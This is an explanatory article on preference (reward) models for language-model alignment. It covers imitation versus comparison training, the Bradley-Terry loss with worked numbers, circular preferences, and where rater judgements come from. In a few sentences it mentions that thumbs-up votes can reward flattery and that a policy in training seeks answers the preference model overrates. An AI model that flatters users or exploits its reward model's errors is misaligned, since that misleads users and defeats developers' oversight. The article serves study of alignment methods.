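# Preference modelling for AI alignment: training models to distinguish good behaviour from bad

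## What is a preference model, and what is it an alternative to?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers train it on judgements about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to change what a language model writes. It is a standard tool of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared it with the simpler method of giving a model good examples to copy. They used the term "preference model", but most recent papers use "reward model". *RRC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, calls the kind that returns only a number "discriminative", to distinguish it from newer "generative" reward models, which write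 their judgement as text.

### Answers as samples

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

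$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The finished answer is one sample from very many possible answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours likely tokens, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most likely one. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which Lambert (2026) defines in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt.

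Pre-training fits these probabilities to a very large body of text, so a likely continuation may not be a good answer. Lambert prompted the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a forum post. The poster's flatmate is two months behind on the rent, the lease is in the poster's name alone, and the poster wants to know how to avoid covering the debt without losing the deposit. Answer A states all of this in two sentences. Answer B, which reads just as smoothly, says that the poster took in a flatmate in the spring, that they share the cooking, and that they get on well. Everything in B is in the post, but B misses the main point. The same policy can produce either answer,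 and the practical problem is to get answers like A more often.

### Making the samples themselves good

Prompting is the method that takes the fewest resources, because it changes only the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. Askell and colleagues placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's request. In each conversation, a person talks to a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt ad hoc, before they had evaluations to tune it on.

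The prompt worked better than one might expect from so little effort. Around 200 test items written for the paper covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each measuring which of two responses a model favours. The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models did better with it than smaller ones. Harmlessness improved too, although no conversation in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The prompt also made the models' text less toxic. On Python programming problems, it worsened the small models' results but helped the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The paper still calls the effect modest relative to the overall goal of alignment.

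In later tests, prompting did somewhat worse than further training. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, gave base models an existing prompt containing a set of rules and three example answers. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark graded by GPT-4, Llama 3 8B averaged 5.75 with this prompt, against 7.86 for Meta's own fine-tuned version. Adding more examples helped only up to somewhere between 10 and 30. The comparison was uneven because the official fine-tuned models had far more data and often preference training as well. When Zhao and colleagues used the same small set of good examples for prompting and fine-tuning, the two methods scored about the same on the first reply of a conversation, but fine-tuning did clearly better on the second.

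A long prompt also costs computation and takes up room in every exchange. Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation to avoid this, by training a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original behaves with it. Let $C$ be the prompt, $p_0$ the original model, $p_\theta$ the copy in training, and $X$ text from a large corpus. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

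where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution, and equals zero only when the two agree. In practice the authors ran their 52-billion-parameter model over the corpus with the prompt in front, stored the probabilities of its 50 likeliest tokens at each position, and trained models of every size to match them.

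Fine-tuning directly on the text of a prompt, $C$, teaches the model that text in general looks like $C$. Context distillation instead preserves the effect of prompting, where the model predicts what would follow $C$. For example, if the prompt contains the numbers 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. If the model is fine-tuned on those numbers instead, it becomes very confident about counting but does not learn to begin at 64.

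The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, though human testers preferred the prompted version around 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the models slightly worse. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, attribute a weakness of the method to its use of fixed training text, which means the distilled model never trains on its own answers. Their version samples answers from the distilled model and trains it to bring its probabilities for each token closer to those of the prompted model. On medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.4% with no prompt, 66.4% with a prompt written for the task, 71.0% after the older form of distillation and 76.3% after the new one. On safety classification, it scored about 83% with both forms of distillation.

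Imitation learning, also called supervised fine-tuning, needs no prompt. Developers collect good examples and train the model to predict them, token by token, by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ are the answer's earlier tokens. For the summary task, they would gather thousands of posts with summaries like A. According to Lambert, the post-training of a language model still begins with this step, which teaches the question-and-answer format that later stages build on.

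### What good examples leave out

Askell and colleagues raise two doubts about stopping there. One is that prompting may only teach a model to imitate "some interpolation of the training distribution", so the model would never perform better than its training data. They give the example of a model that copies honest-sounding people and may therefore imply that it can book a flight, when honesty would require it to know what it can actually do. The same worry applies to imitation learning.

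Imitation doesn't always limit a model to the skill of those it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. The gain came from sampling at low temperature. Players make different mistakes, so choosing the likeliest move works rather like taking a majority vote among them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, but a model that imitated 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature one, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Abreu and colleagues also found that a model can outdo its sources if people write mostly about what they know, or if it can combine facts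 that no single source had together.

This depends on the sources making different errors. If most people who summarise forum posts leave out the awkward question at the end, their errors do not cancel, and the majority vote favours B. A model trained by imitation can do better than its examples, but the loss does not measure quality, so it does not push the model to do so.

The other doubt is whether imitation teaches a model what to avoid. Askell and colleagues expected more from learning distinctions, "not just what to do but also what not to do", than from imitation. The imitation loss raises the probability of A. Since probabilities must sum to one, the total probability of all other responses falls, but the loss does not specifically lower the probability of B. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) add in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation training does not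 distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms, and that it pushes the model to put probability on every human example, including the poor ones.

Adding bad examples with warnings attached does little to fix this. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code with warnings against using it wrote vulnerable programs 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same code without warnings and 16.7% at baseline. Training a model to predict a text teaches it to produce that text, however the text is labelled. To teach a model to avoid bad examples, the training objective itself has to make the model less likely to produce them.

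Some evidence suggests that it is worth training on bad examples as well as good ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training on good samples alone is stable but keeps the policy close to the distribution that produced the data, which limits how far it can improve before new samples are needed. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found a critical phase of training in which one more negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example, though this ratio applies only to that phase.

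### Three objectives for telling good from bad

Askell and colleagues compare three training objectives. Imitation learning uses the ordinary next-token loss to train the model to write text like A, the good example. It does not use B.

Binary discrimination trains a model to tell a correct sample from an incorrect one. It suits data with only two possible labels, such as Python functions that pass or fail their tests, or ethics questions that ask only whether an action is acceptable.

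Ranked preference modelling applies where samples differ in quality along a continuum, as summaries do. The model gives each sample a score, and training aims to make the order of the scores match the order of quality. A summary that mentioned the unpaid rent but forgot the deposit would be worse than A and better than B, and it would be odd to call it simply correct or incorrect. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. B would score well on accuracy and coherence but badly on coverage.

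The last two objectives differ more in their data than in their training method. Askell and colleagues trained both on pairs, using the same loss to push the better sample's score above the worse one's. They acknowledge that the distinction can be ambiguous, since code either passes a test or fails it, while its quality seems to be a matter of degree. They also class HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as ranked because the labelled answer is only the most sensible of those offered, though classing it as binary would also be reasonable.

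Imitation learning can be included in the comparison because a language model already gives each answer a score of sorts, the average log-probability of its tokens. We can then measure how often that score, or a preference model's, ranks the better answer first. But log-probability measures how expected a text is rather than how good it is, and a bland, fluent answer like B may well be more expected than A. In these experiments, ranked preference modelling clearly beat imitation learning, while binary discrimination did little better than imitation.

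### A scorer writes no text

To build a preference model, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that returns one number. It might return 1.7 for the post with answer A and −0.4 for the post with answer B. The preference model cannot write a summary, so developers still need a policy to do that. Askell and colleagues name two ways to use the scores to improve the policy's output. The preference model can filter finished samples, or it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the policy to earn higher scores. Filtering can only select from the samples it is given, so if every sample leaves out the unpaid rent, the highest-scoring one does too.

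Preference modelling is therefore only partly an alternative to imitation. It replaces the training signal, so the policy is trained to produce text that scores well rather than to match a given text. Lambert describes this as a change from updates on single tokens to feedback on whole responses, including responses to avoid. But the policy usually starts as a model trained by imitation. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries, then used it as the starting point for both the policy and the preference model. Lambert likewise holds that RLHF needs a strong starting point and cannot solve every problem alone. He describes current practice as supervised fine-tuning, then preference fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

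### From robots to language models, 2017 to 2021

The method comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a non-human shape. People compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward function from their choices. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Akrour, Wilson and others had worked on reinforcement learning from preferences years earlier, in much simpler settings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They used 5,000 human comparisons to change the style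 of its text, and people preferred the result to the original model's output 86% of the time. For summaries they used 60,000 comparisons, but the resulting models were what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick check of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020 with larger models, closer supervision of the labellers and 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. A year later, Askell and colleagues used the same summary data as one of their tests to find out on which kinds of task a preference model improves on imitation.

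## How is a preference model trained on comparisons?

### Turning a language model into a scorer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, turns every token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises it layer by layer, using the tokens that came before. In an ordinary language model, the output layer then converts each final vector into one number per vocabulary token, and these numbers become the probabilities of the next token. To make a preference model, developers put a much smaller layer in its place:

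$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h_T+b$$

Here $h_T$ is the final vector at the last token of the prompt and answer, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $r$ is the score. In Askell and colleagues' largest model, each vector has 8,192 entries and the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so the usual output layer needs over 500 million weights, while the scoring layer needs about eight thousand. Nearly all of a preference model's weights therefore come from the original language model, and training usually adjusts them along with the new layer.

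The score comes from the last token's vector because each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole answer.

The model also needs a signal that the answer has ended. If summary B, which leaves out the unpaid rent, ended with "they get on well", adding "but the flatmate owes two months' rent" would make it a much better summary. Askell and colleagues add a special end-of-context token to every text and read the score at that token, which noticeably improved their preference models. They suggest this helps because a word or two can reverse the meaning of a statement, so it helps to mark that no more words are coming. They also suggest that without the token, the model has to produce a sensible score everywhere the text might stop, rather than only where it does.

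The starting model can be a raw pre-trained model or one that has had further training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from a model already trained by imitation learning. They used preference models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training the larger ones could be unstable.

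### From a comparison to a loss

The new layer starts with no useful weights, and nobody has told the model what score any answer deserves. The data contain only verdicts that one answer is better than another. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which suits the ranking of sports teams, connects the two. It gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $u_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ to $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$. If we write each strength as $u=e^{r}$ and divide the top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$, we get

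$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equivalently, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first answer wins.

Training looks for scores that make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. For one comparison, this means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability given to the verdict:

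$$L=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})=\log\big(1+e^{\,r_{\text{bad}}-r_{\text{good}}}\big)$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Subtracting the two scores cancels the constant $b$ and leaves $w\cdot(h_{\text{good}}-h_{\text{bad}})$, so the features are the differences between the two answers' vectors.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain what the Bradley–Terry model assumes about raters. It assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each rater perceives this value plus a personal bias and picks the answer that looks better. It also assumes that the differences between the biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution. Using a normal distribution instead gives the Thurstone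 model of 1927. Sun and colleagues say Bradley–Terry is preferred because it is convenient and fits data better. The choice of distribution probably matters less than the assumption that every answer has one value on one scale.

### The summary example in numbers

Suppose that, partway through training, the model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$. If the rater picks A, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.8})=0.37$. If the rater picks B, through carelessness or different taste, the loss is $\log(1+e^{0.8})=1.17$. A model that gave both summaries the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

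The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change each score, has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{good}}}=-\sigma(r_{\text{bad}}-r_{\text{good}}),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{bad}}}=+\sigma(r_{\text{bad}}-r_{\text{good}})$$

The size of each score's gradient is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient.

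| Label | Probability given to the label | Loss | Gradient on A's score | Gradient on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.69 | 0.37 | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| B is better | 0.31 | 1.17 | +0.69 | −0.69 |

With the expected label, training raises A's score and lowers B's with a gradient of size 0.31. With the reversed label, it lowers A's score and raises B's, and the gradient is more than twice as large. The gradient shrinks when the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, falling to 0.05 at a score difference of 3. It is close to its maximum of 1 when the model confidently disagrees with the label, which happens both when the model makes a confident mistake and when a clear-cut pair is labelled wrongly.

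If 69 of every 100 raters chose A, the two forces would balance at a difference of 0.8, since 69 pushes of 0.31 equal 31 pushes of 0.69. If all of them chose A, the loss would keep pushing the scores apart at any finite difference, though more weakly as the difference grew. In practice, the training set usually holds only one judgement per pair, so the model has to infer the proportions from similar pairs.

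### Why only differences matter

If we add 5 to both scores, A has 6.2 and B has 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the prediction, the loss and the gradient do not change. We can even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss, as long as every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt.

A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. This sets one constant for the whole model but leaves the differences between prompts undetermined. Unlike adding a constant, multiplying the scores changes the predicted preferences. If we double them, the difference becomes 1.6 and the predicted preference for A rises to 83%.

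Sun and colleagues point out that the mathematics doesn't require both answers in a comparison to come from the same prompt. They trained preference models on comparisons across prompts, using an existing preference model in place of human raters. When choosing among 500 sampled answers, these models picked better ones than models trained on same-prompt pairs did. The gain was largest when the answers to a single prompt were very similar. The simulation doesn't test whether people could compare answers to different prompts, such as a summary and a recipe, as reliably as a program can.

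### Building a ranking out of pairs

Because each answer's score is a single number, the scores rank all the answers, including pairs that nobody compared. Suppose C is the summary that mentions the unpaid rent but forgets the deposit. If raters' choices put A's score 0.5 above C's, and C's 0.6 above B's, then A's must be 1.1 above B's. The model then predicts that 75% of raters would prefer A to B, even though it wasn't trained on that comparison. Elo ratings for chess players work the same way. Askell and colleagues used the same loss to give whole language models Elo ratings, based on about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons.

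Rating a few players is much easier than scoring answers, however. Sun and colleagues describe a public contest in which 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with each model appearing in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A training set for a preference model typically compares each answer only once, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for each. The method works because the model computes scores from features that answers share, so a judgment of one summary that omits the main point also affects the scores of similar summaries. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way recovers the true scores up to a constant if there are enough comparisons, the assumptions about raters hold, and the true score changes smoothly with the features.

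Rankings also make labelling faster. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked them to rank them. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. At first the researchers shuffled these pairs into one dataset, and the model overfitted (it fitted the training examples too closely) in a single pass. The pairs from one ranking are closely related, and each answer appears in up to $K-1$ of them, so the model trained on the same text repeatedly.

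Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step and average the losses:

$$L=\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i\succ j}\log\big(1+e^{\,r_j-r_i}\big)$$

The model now scores each answer only once per step, which saves a lot of computation, and it predicted held-out comparisons much better. Lambert explains that the averaging also balances the prompts, since without it a prompt with nine answers would carry six times the weight of a prompt with four.

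### Fitting yes-or-no labels into the same form

When a dataset had only yes-or-no labels, Askell and colleagues made pairs by adding the labels to the text. For an acceptable action, the better text was the description followed by "acceptable", and the worse text was the same description followed by "unacceptable". At test time, the model scores both texts, and the label in the higher-scoring one is its prediction. For computer programs, they paired a version that passed its tests with one that failed.

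They admit that this loss is unnatural for such tasks, where the usual approach is just to predict whether an example is correct. They accepted it so that a single architecture could handle every dataset and transfer what it learned between them. The same method can also split a ranking into two pairs. If A is better than B, "good: A" is preferred to "bad: A" in one pair, and "bad: B" is preferred to "good: B" in the other.

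### Why imitation came back in

Askell and colleagues often gave their preference models an extra stage of training on large public datasets, such as votes on forum answers, before the small target dataset. In this pre-training stage the comparison loss alone did badly. They therefore combined it with the ordinary imitation loss on the better text of each pair:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\lambda L_{\text{PM}}+\mu L_{\text{LM, good}}$$

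Here $L_{\text{PM}}$ is the comparison loss, $L_{\text{LM, good}}$ is the next-token loss, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights, both set to 1. The imitation term needs next-token predictions, so a model trained this way keeps its original output layer alongside the scoring layer.

To see which loss mattered, they pre-trained models on Reddit data with each loss alone and with both, then fine-tuned them all identically on summaries and on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. The imitation loss alone made hardly any difference compared with skipping this pre-training. The comparison loss alone helped when there were few fine-tuning examples, but with more examples the model ended up worse than one that had skipped this pre-training. Using both losses helped consistently, and the pattern was similar on the other datasets.

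They suggest that a model trained only on comparisons can rely on superficial features, such as length or how often certain words occur, which predict forum votes but transfer poorly, and that training it to predict the text as well forces it to keep richer information about language. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. The experiment shows that the combination works. Imitation alone did nothing, which rules out the simplest alternative, that the model merely benefited from more training on language.

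### Preferences that go in a circle

A single score cannot represent a circular preference. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the scores would have to satisfy $r_X>r_Y>r_Z>r_X$, which is impossible. The log-odds that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X must add up to zero.

Combined preferences can form a circle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose summary X is thorough, Y is short and Z is warmly written. One rater ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and another Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these verdicts fits them best by giving all three summaries the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, even though the raters split two to one each time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that something similar happens inside language models that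 act as judges, where several orderings, each consistent in itself, can combine to produce choices that look incoherent.

It is less clear how common circles are. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looked for cases in which a language-model judge preferred the first answer to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third, and reports a rate of 10.8% for Llama 3 8B. That figure is for one small AI judge, not human raters. It also isn't direct evidence against Bradley–Terry, because noise produces circles too. If we compare three equally good answers by tossing a coin for each pair, the results form a circle one time in four. Bradley–Terry rules out only circles in the underlying probabilities, and detecting those requires repeated judgements of the same pairs, which preference datasets seldom contain. Developers can't detect them from the loss either. *What Does Preference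 Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry scores can be fitted to data that do not have the structure the model assumes, and it is then unclear whether the scores recover the real preferences.

### Models that compare answers directly

One way around the problem is to give the model both answers at once and have it predict which is better. Such a model can represent any pattern of preferences, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes practical drawbacks. Comparing $K$ answers with one another takes a number of runs that grows with $K^2$ instead of $K$, and the prediction depends partly on which answer comes first, even after training on shuffled orders.

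Their General Preference Model computes a vector for each answer separately, so the computation grows only in proportion to $K$, and then combines two vectors into a score. In the simplest version, each answer is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the score of one answer against another is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Swapping the answers changes the sign of the score. If three arrows are 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next in a circle, with a score of 0.87 and a predicted preference of 70%. Bradley–Terry is a special case in which one coordinate of each vector holds the usual score and the other is constant. On a dataset built to contain circles, the new model was nearly perfect, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the mathematics to older work in utility theory designed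 to allow such circles.

The picture of arrows also shows a weakness. An answer can beat all three members of the circle only if its arrow lies less than half a turn behind each of theirs, and no arrow does. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove a general version: whatever fixed number of dimensions one allows, there is some circle for which the model cannot also represent an answer better than every member. This is awkward, because a safe and accurate answer should be able to beat a set of bad ones however those compare with each other. They propose adding the two kinds of score together:

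$$s(y_i,y_j)=(r_i-r_j)+v_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

The first part is the ordinary Bradley–Terry difference. In the second, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the answers' vectors and $W$ is a matrix chosen so that swapping the answers reverses its sign. The paper highlights a gain of 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a public test of preference models, with Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Most of that benchmark assumes that some answers are better than others, so it could hardly show a large benefit from modelling circular preferences.

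A model of this kind also changes the goal of training. If preferences form a circle, no answer is best, so methods that use these models search for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### The price of flexibility

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (October 2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, give a reason to prefer single scores where they fit. They consider $K$ possible answers to one prompt, with $n$ independent labels on every pair, and assume that each answer has a true score. For simplicity, they set the probability that one answer is preferred to another at one half plus the first answer's score minus the second's.

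An unrestricted pairwise model estimates each pair from its own $n$ labels. A scoring model estimates each answer's score from all $K-1$ pairs that include it, so errors in single comparisons tend to average out. The authors then bound the largest error across all pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{(pairwise)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}\quad\text{(scores)}$$

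where $M$ is the number of pairs. The first bound is larger by a factor that grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$. With 100 answers, 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, the limits come to about 0.25 and 0.04. The largest error is the one to watch because a policy in training searches for answers that the preference model overrates, so a single bad mistake may matter more than many small ones.

The authors call the argument heuristic, and it favours the scoring model. It assumes that preferences contain no circles, but where circles exist, a single score has an error that no amount of data will remove. It also compares upper limits on the errors rather than the errors themselves. Its pairwise model shares nothing between pairs, whereas a neural network such as the General Preference Model computes every verdict from shared weights, so it pools some information across pairs. The real gap is probably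 smaller than $\sqrt{K}$. Still, the argument seems right about which model has the smaller error, and while circles remain hard to find in human data, it supports keeping the simpler model as the default.

### Other ways to set the scores

Several alternatives still give each answer one score but change how the model learns it. When raters have graded the answers as well as ordering them, developers can train the model to leave a bigger gap between the scores of answers whose grades are further apart. *UltraFeedback* (2023) does this by subtracting a margin between 0 and 1 from the difference in scores before calculating the loss. If the margin for the two summaries were 0.5, their difference of 0.8 would count as only 0.3, and the loss would rise from 0.37 to 0.55. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead treats an answer's quality as a probability distribution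 and shows that Bradley–Terry follows from this under particular assumptions.

Sun and colleagues question whether the Bradley–Terry loss is needed, since picking the best of several samples requires only the right order, not accurate probabilities. They split every pair, train an ordinary classifier to predict from one answer alone whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's raw output as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs with six base models, classifiers generally selected better answers than Bradley–Terry models did, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Since raters often disagree, the noisier conditions may be closer to ordinary practice. But the labels came from an existing preference model, with errors added artificially, and the scorers were small models working on fixed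 vectors from a language model, so the result may not hold for large preference models trained in full.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, object to the continuous scores that all these methods produce. Two equally good answers will almost never get exactly the same score, and a policy in training can learn from the meaningless difference. Their example is a question with several correct answers, which asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a widely used preference model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, a higher score than Farah's.

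The Bradley–Terry loss favours equal scores when raters split evenly between two answers. But a single verdict on a pair always pushes the scores apart, and the model may learn to base that difference on an irrelevant feature, such as fame.

Their remedy needs no retraining. They run the preference model four times on each answer, randomly switching off 2% of its units each time, to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then group answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of one another, and replace each answer's score with its group's rank. On the part of RewardBench 2 that deals with ties, this raised the share of equally good pairs that received nearly equal scores from 41% to 79% for a preference model called GRM. It also lowered the share of better answers that scored clearly above worse ones from 97% to 83%. Both changes were smaller for the other three models they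 tested.

The researchers also trained policies on the grouped scores. In 10 of 24 comparisons, these policies did better than policies trained on the raw scores by more than one standard deviation. The researchers count none of the other 14 results as significantly worse, though in one the average on a mathematics test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of the three runs failed. All the policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers chose the grouping distances using only 13 handwritten prompts.

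## Where do the judgements come from, and how many are needed?

To learn scores with the Bradley–Terry loss, a preference model needs judgements of which response is better. Developers pay raters for these judgements, take them from votes on public forums, or generate them with another language model. These sources differ in price by a factor of a hundred or more and introduce different errors. A preference model also keeps some biases of the language model it is built from, whatever comparisons it trains on.

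### Paid raters

A rater usually sees a prompt with two answers side by side and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Most developers discard the strength of the preference and train only on which answer the rater preferred. Chat products also collect thumbs-up votes from users, which can reward flattery.

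Nvidia has released some of the largest open collections of judgements. One of them, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses on a six-point scale with no option for a tie, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but could not use language models. The researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another for each pair, and dropped the pair if these lay more than two points apart. This left 40,476 comparisons.

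The raters agreed very well on these, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But the researchers calculated it after removing the outliers and the most disputed pairs, so it is little evidence of how often two raters agree before such filtering.

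Agreement figures without that filtering are much lower. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, three raters compared pairs of replies. Any two raters picked the same reply 57.6% of the time on average, when chance would give 50%. Three raters is a small sample, and tastes in emotional support differ, so agreement on ordinary questions is probably higher.

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten raters repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better".

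As a rough model, suppose a rater has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability $p$ each time. The rater's labels from two sessions then match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p=0.8$. Even a perfect preference model would predict only 80% of such labels. If three raters shared the same favourite and made independent mistakes, their majority would pick it about 90% of the time, which is a good reason to pay for several judgements of each pair. But a majority vote reduces only random error, not disagreement between raters who want different things.

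Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no preference. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research, which found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In experiments on two public datasets, they excluded the raters who answered most inconsistently. This reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on which raters are counted, though the experiments don't establish that the remaining raters are right. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as with summaries A and B.

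Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert estimates that each one costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10. He says a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with data delivered weekly over six weeks. At those prices it would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons, and the buyer often has to throw out a good part of the early batches while the two sides settle the instructions. Models also differ in how they write, so developers want comparisons between answers from the model they are training, and they need new ones as that model changes. Meta collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

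Developers publish very little about their human preference data. According to Lambert, no open model in 2026 comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected them. Many newcomers therefore use AI labels or somebody else's preference model instead of collecting human data.

### Votes on public forums

Public forums are a free source of judgements, because their users have compared answers for years. Askell and colleagues added a stage of training on such data, which they call preference model pre-training. They built 8.3 million comparison pairs for it from public sources. Buying that many would have cost between $8 million and $83 million at the prices Lambert gives.

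About 70% of the pairs, 5.8 million, came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The researchers gave each answer a score of $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. They paired answers to the same question that had different scores. Answers with 3 and 30 upvotes score 2 and 5, so they could form a pair. Answers with 3 and 4 upvotes both score 2, so they could not, unless the questioner had accepted one of them. The logarithm keeps small differences in votes, which may be accidental, from counting as preferences.

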